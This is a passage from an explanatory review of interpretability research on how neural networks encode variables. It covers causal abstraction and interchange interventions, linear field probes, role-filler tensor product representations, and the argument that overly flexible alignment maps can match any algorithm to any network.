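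In a network with 20 neurons, two neurons closely tracked the count, but swapping them gave the predicted output only 39.9 per cent of the time. Swapping a single learned direction raised this to 82.6 per cent, so correlation would have located the count in the wrong place. Grant and colleagues found that direction with a more flexible version of the search, which replaces the rotation with any invertible linear map of a certain form.

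The counts were only approximately like the integers in a program, because swaps failed more often when the counts were large or far apart. Grant and colleagues therefore call the variables graded. The gradient may partly reflect more training on small counts, because a network that counts to 20 passes through every smaller number, and the data used to train the alignment also contained more small counts.

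Linear maps were less informative about the program than rotations. When items and responses used the same token, rotations worked poorly, even for a program that the researchers wrote to fit the pattern in the activations (58.1 per cent). Linear maps exceeded 95 per cent for both original programs, because the single count equals the number of items minus the number of responses, and a linear map can do the subtraction. Grant and colleagues conclude only that one can recover and control these variables, not that the network has them in the way the other networks do. Linear maps fit an additional program less well, reaching 72.2 per cent on one version of the task and 89.4 per cent on the other.

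Small transformers solved the task by adding up contributions from all the earlier tokens at each step, positive for items and negative for responses, rather than by keeping a running count. In a two-layer transformer, Grant and colleagues replaced the whole activation vector after the first layer with one from another sequence, and the network still followed its original sequence 96.4 per cent of the time. If the network had stored a count, it would have continued from the new number. Two networks can evidently give the same answers with different variables, so behaviour alone doesn't show which variables a network has.

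### Values that are functions

A day of the week is a single value, but a model reading an ambiguous sentence might need to represent how likely each day is. Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, propose features whose values are functions over a space. A belief about someone's location, for example, assigns a probability to every place on a map. An ordinary linear probe has one vector and gives one reading. Their linear field probe has a vector w(s) for every point s in the space, and so gives a reading at every point:

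f(s) = w(s) · h

Yocum and colleagues prove that the shape these vectors trace out determines exactly which functions the activations can represent linearly.

An idealised example with the days of the week shows why. Suppose the model adds the vectors for Monday and Thursday to represent that the day could be either one. The table gives the readings if the seven day vectors lie on one circle, and if they also go twice round a second circle of the same size over the week.

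| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One circle | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.28 | −0.45 | −0.28 |
| Two circles | 1.72 | −0.72 | −0.72 | 1.72 | 0.12 | −2.25 | 0.12 |

On one circle, every function is a single wave with one peak, so the mixture looks like Tuesday or Wednesday. The second circle allows two peaks, which fall on the right days. Ripples in a curve could therefore help a model represent uncertainty. Llama shows no sign of doing this with weekdays, since ambiguous sentences mostly moved its activations towards the centre along one day's radius.

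*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) used linear field probes on a language model's representations of bell-shaped distributions with a standard deviation of 100 and means from 300 to 700. Probes for neighbouring means were similar, which the paper takes as evidence of a single field over the mean rather than a collection of unrelated classifiers. A feature field fits the definition of a variable, with functions as its values, but probes show only that it can be read from the model's representations.

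### Roles and fillers

Variables also have to keep their values apart. If a model represents a sentence by adding one vector per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same sum. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, test an older solution from cognitive science, in which each word is a filler that the network binds to a role, such as subject or object. In the terms used here, the role is the variable and the filler is its value. The activation vector is

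x = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

The tensor product ⊗ multiplies each entry of the filler's vector f by each entry of the role's vector r and arranges the results in a grid. W and b turn the sum of the grids into a vector. Suppose "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). If we ignore the verb, adding the word vectors gives (4, 3) for both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". The summed grid for "cats chase dogs" has columns (1, 2) and (3, 1), in that order, and the one for "dogs chase cats" has the same columns in reverse order.

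McCoy and colleagues trained networks to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. They fitted the formula to the networks' encodings and fed its vectors to the part of the network that produces the output. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, the networks still gave the whole correct answer at least 97 per cent of the time on average, for every combination of four architectures and three tasks. Roles that ignored order did badly. Roles defined by a letter's two neighbours also did worse, even though there are 729 of them and only 21 positional roles, so the success isn't simply due to having many parameters.

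The paper reports similar structure in seven open language models. In one intervention, the researchers edited the encoding of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" to the lawyer, and the model behaved as though it had read the altered sentence. The formula also worked for new combinations, such as "scientist" as a subject after being fitted only to sentences with "scientist" in other roles. This is good evidence that fillers and roles are separate parts, because if every pair had a separate vector, there would be no basis for predicting an unseen pair.

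The researchers must still propose the roles, and a flexible set of roles can reproduce a simpler one. A good fit therefore shows that some arrangement of this kind is sufficient, but not which one the network uses.

In their simplified form, the onion representations in small recurrent networks fit the same formula, with the single numbers 1, 0.1 and 0.01 as roles. Linear methods can recover every filler exactly only if the role vectors are linearly independent, and these three are not, because they lie on one line. A linear probe therefore can't read all the fillers in an onion at once, even though they are present.

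### When the map does the computing

The main objection to causal abstraction concerns the map that finds the variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that satisfies five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activation vectors, at every layer.
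- At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to pair with the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

In the weekday problem, for example, each prompt has its own activation vector, so a sufficiently flexible map can identify the prompt, determine that its starting day is Monday, and put "Monday" in the coordinates reserved for the starting day. After the researcher swaps in "Friday", the reverse map only has to send the new combination to some activation vector that makes the model answer Sunday. The third assumption guarantees that such a vector exists. The test succeeds because the map does the calendar arithmetic, regardless of how the network computes its answers.

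Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can also be learned in practice. One experiment used a small network that classifies two pairs of vectors as alike if the vectors match in both pairs or in neither. Accuracy fell sharply in the third layer with linear maps, but stayed close to perfect in every layer when the map was a reversible neural network. With the reversible map, accuracy exceeded 80 per cent even when the small network had random weights.

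They repeated this with the Pythia language models on sentences in which one person gives something to another. The program's only inner variable is whether the giver is the person named first. Nonlinear maps matched this program perfectly to models with random weights, and also matched it to trained models too small to do the task. These cases go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. In the comparison task, however, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent for a program that simply stores the first vector, probably because the map was too small.

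### Restrictions on the map

One reply is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task, whereas an eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect from the start. But this reply assumes that the network encodes the variable linearly. A researcher who adopts it can't use the results as evidence for linear encoding, and would miss nonlinear encodings such as onion representations. This is the dilemma in the paper's title. Causal abstraction can't settle the dispute about geometry, because researchers already assume a geometry when they choose which maps to allow.

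Another reply is to require that the map generalise. Philosophers had met the same problem decades earlier, when they noticed that very loose mappings let almost any physical system implement almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues argue that prediction and generalisation are the most promising way to approach it. Sutter and colleagues' own results give this some support, because accuracy was low when they tested a map on people's names that were not in its training data. But the same kind of map worked on new examples with familiar names, even in random networks, so the result depends on what is new in the test. Feucht and colleagues' transfer is a more demanding test than either of these, because it crossed from one kind of problem to another.

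Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Suppose the activations have two coordinates, this neuron's value and a score that makes the model write a plural verb when it is positive. They are (−1, −0.5) for "the man" and (1, −0.5) for "the woman". Replacing the man's component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the woman's changes his vector to (0, 0.5). The score is now positive, so the model writes "are". Gender seems to control whether the verb is plural, although the model never uses gender for that purpose.

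A simple check would expose this illusion. If both sentences are about women, the swap changes nothing and the model writes "is", while a program in which gender sets the verb would require "are". But the paper also reports that distributed alignment search, using linear maps, found such features in trained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. High accuracy after swaps is therefore necessary for a variable but not sufficient. Tracing the weights that connect the input side to the output side would be stronger evidence.

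### Above the geometry

Directions, subspaces and manifolds are still needed to describe how a network encodes each value of a variable. The examples so far use very different encodings.

| Variable | Values | Encoding | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count in recurrent networks | Whole numbers up to 20 | Steps along a line | Add or subtract one |
| Characters so far, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1 to 150 | A curve in six dimensions | Compare with line width |
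| Sum in calendar problems, Llama | Whole numbers | Several circles | Convert to a month or day |
| Token at a position, onion | 30 symbols | Size of the token's vector | Remove the outermost token |
| Day of the week, Llama | Seven days | Points in order around a ring | Probably look up a number |

The first two rows describe much the same variable with different geometry. The table can also include the onion, which doesn't fit well under any definition based on directions or subspaces. Counting variables also gives a reasonable answer to whether the weekdays are one feature or seven. They are one variable with seven values, unless someone finds an operation that uses the positions in between. Prieto and colleagues' value-coding features are variables too if the network uses their values.

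Some ambiguity about units remains even with variables. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit in which B₁ records whether one pair of inputs matches, B₂ records whether a second pair matches, and C records whether B₁ and B₂ agree. One can also describe this circuit with B₁ and C as the intermediate variables, because comparing those two recovers B₂. The two counting programs that fitted Grant and colleagues' networks are related in a similar way. Causal abstraction also requires separate parts of the network for separate variables, so a single alignment couldn't include both "giraffe" and the fifty attributes that make up its vector.

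### Finding variables without guessing

Every test so far began with a program that someone had already thought of. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* why it is hard to work without one. Mathematical results show that no method can recover the underlying variables from data without further assumptions, because many sets of variables explain the data equally well. The sparsity of an autoencoder is one such assumption, but it doesn't guarantee a unique answer.

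Joshi and colleagues favour assumptions that researchers can state and check. One method, the sparse shift autoencoder, learns from pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown respects. If the pairs vary enough, it provably recovers the concepts that changed, up to their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together, the method can't separate them. Researchers then need different data, such as cheerful and gloomy texts on the same topic.

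An unsupervised search can still suggest variables that nobody would have guessed. Goodfire's essay describes a curve that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". A sparse autoencoder covers the curve with 23 atoms, whose labels include words beginning with "Hor", statistical correlation and human evolution, but none of the labels mentions rhyme. The curve suggests a set of values and an encoding, but the essay identifies no operation that uses them. Researchers could test for one with an interchange intervention, copying the position for "door" into a line of verse that ends in "wire" and checking whether the model's next rhyme changes.
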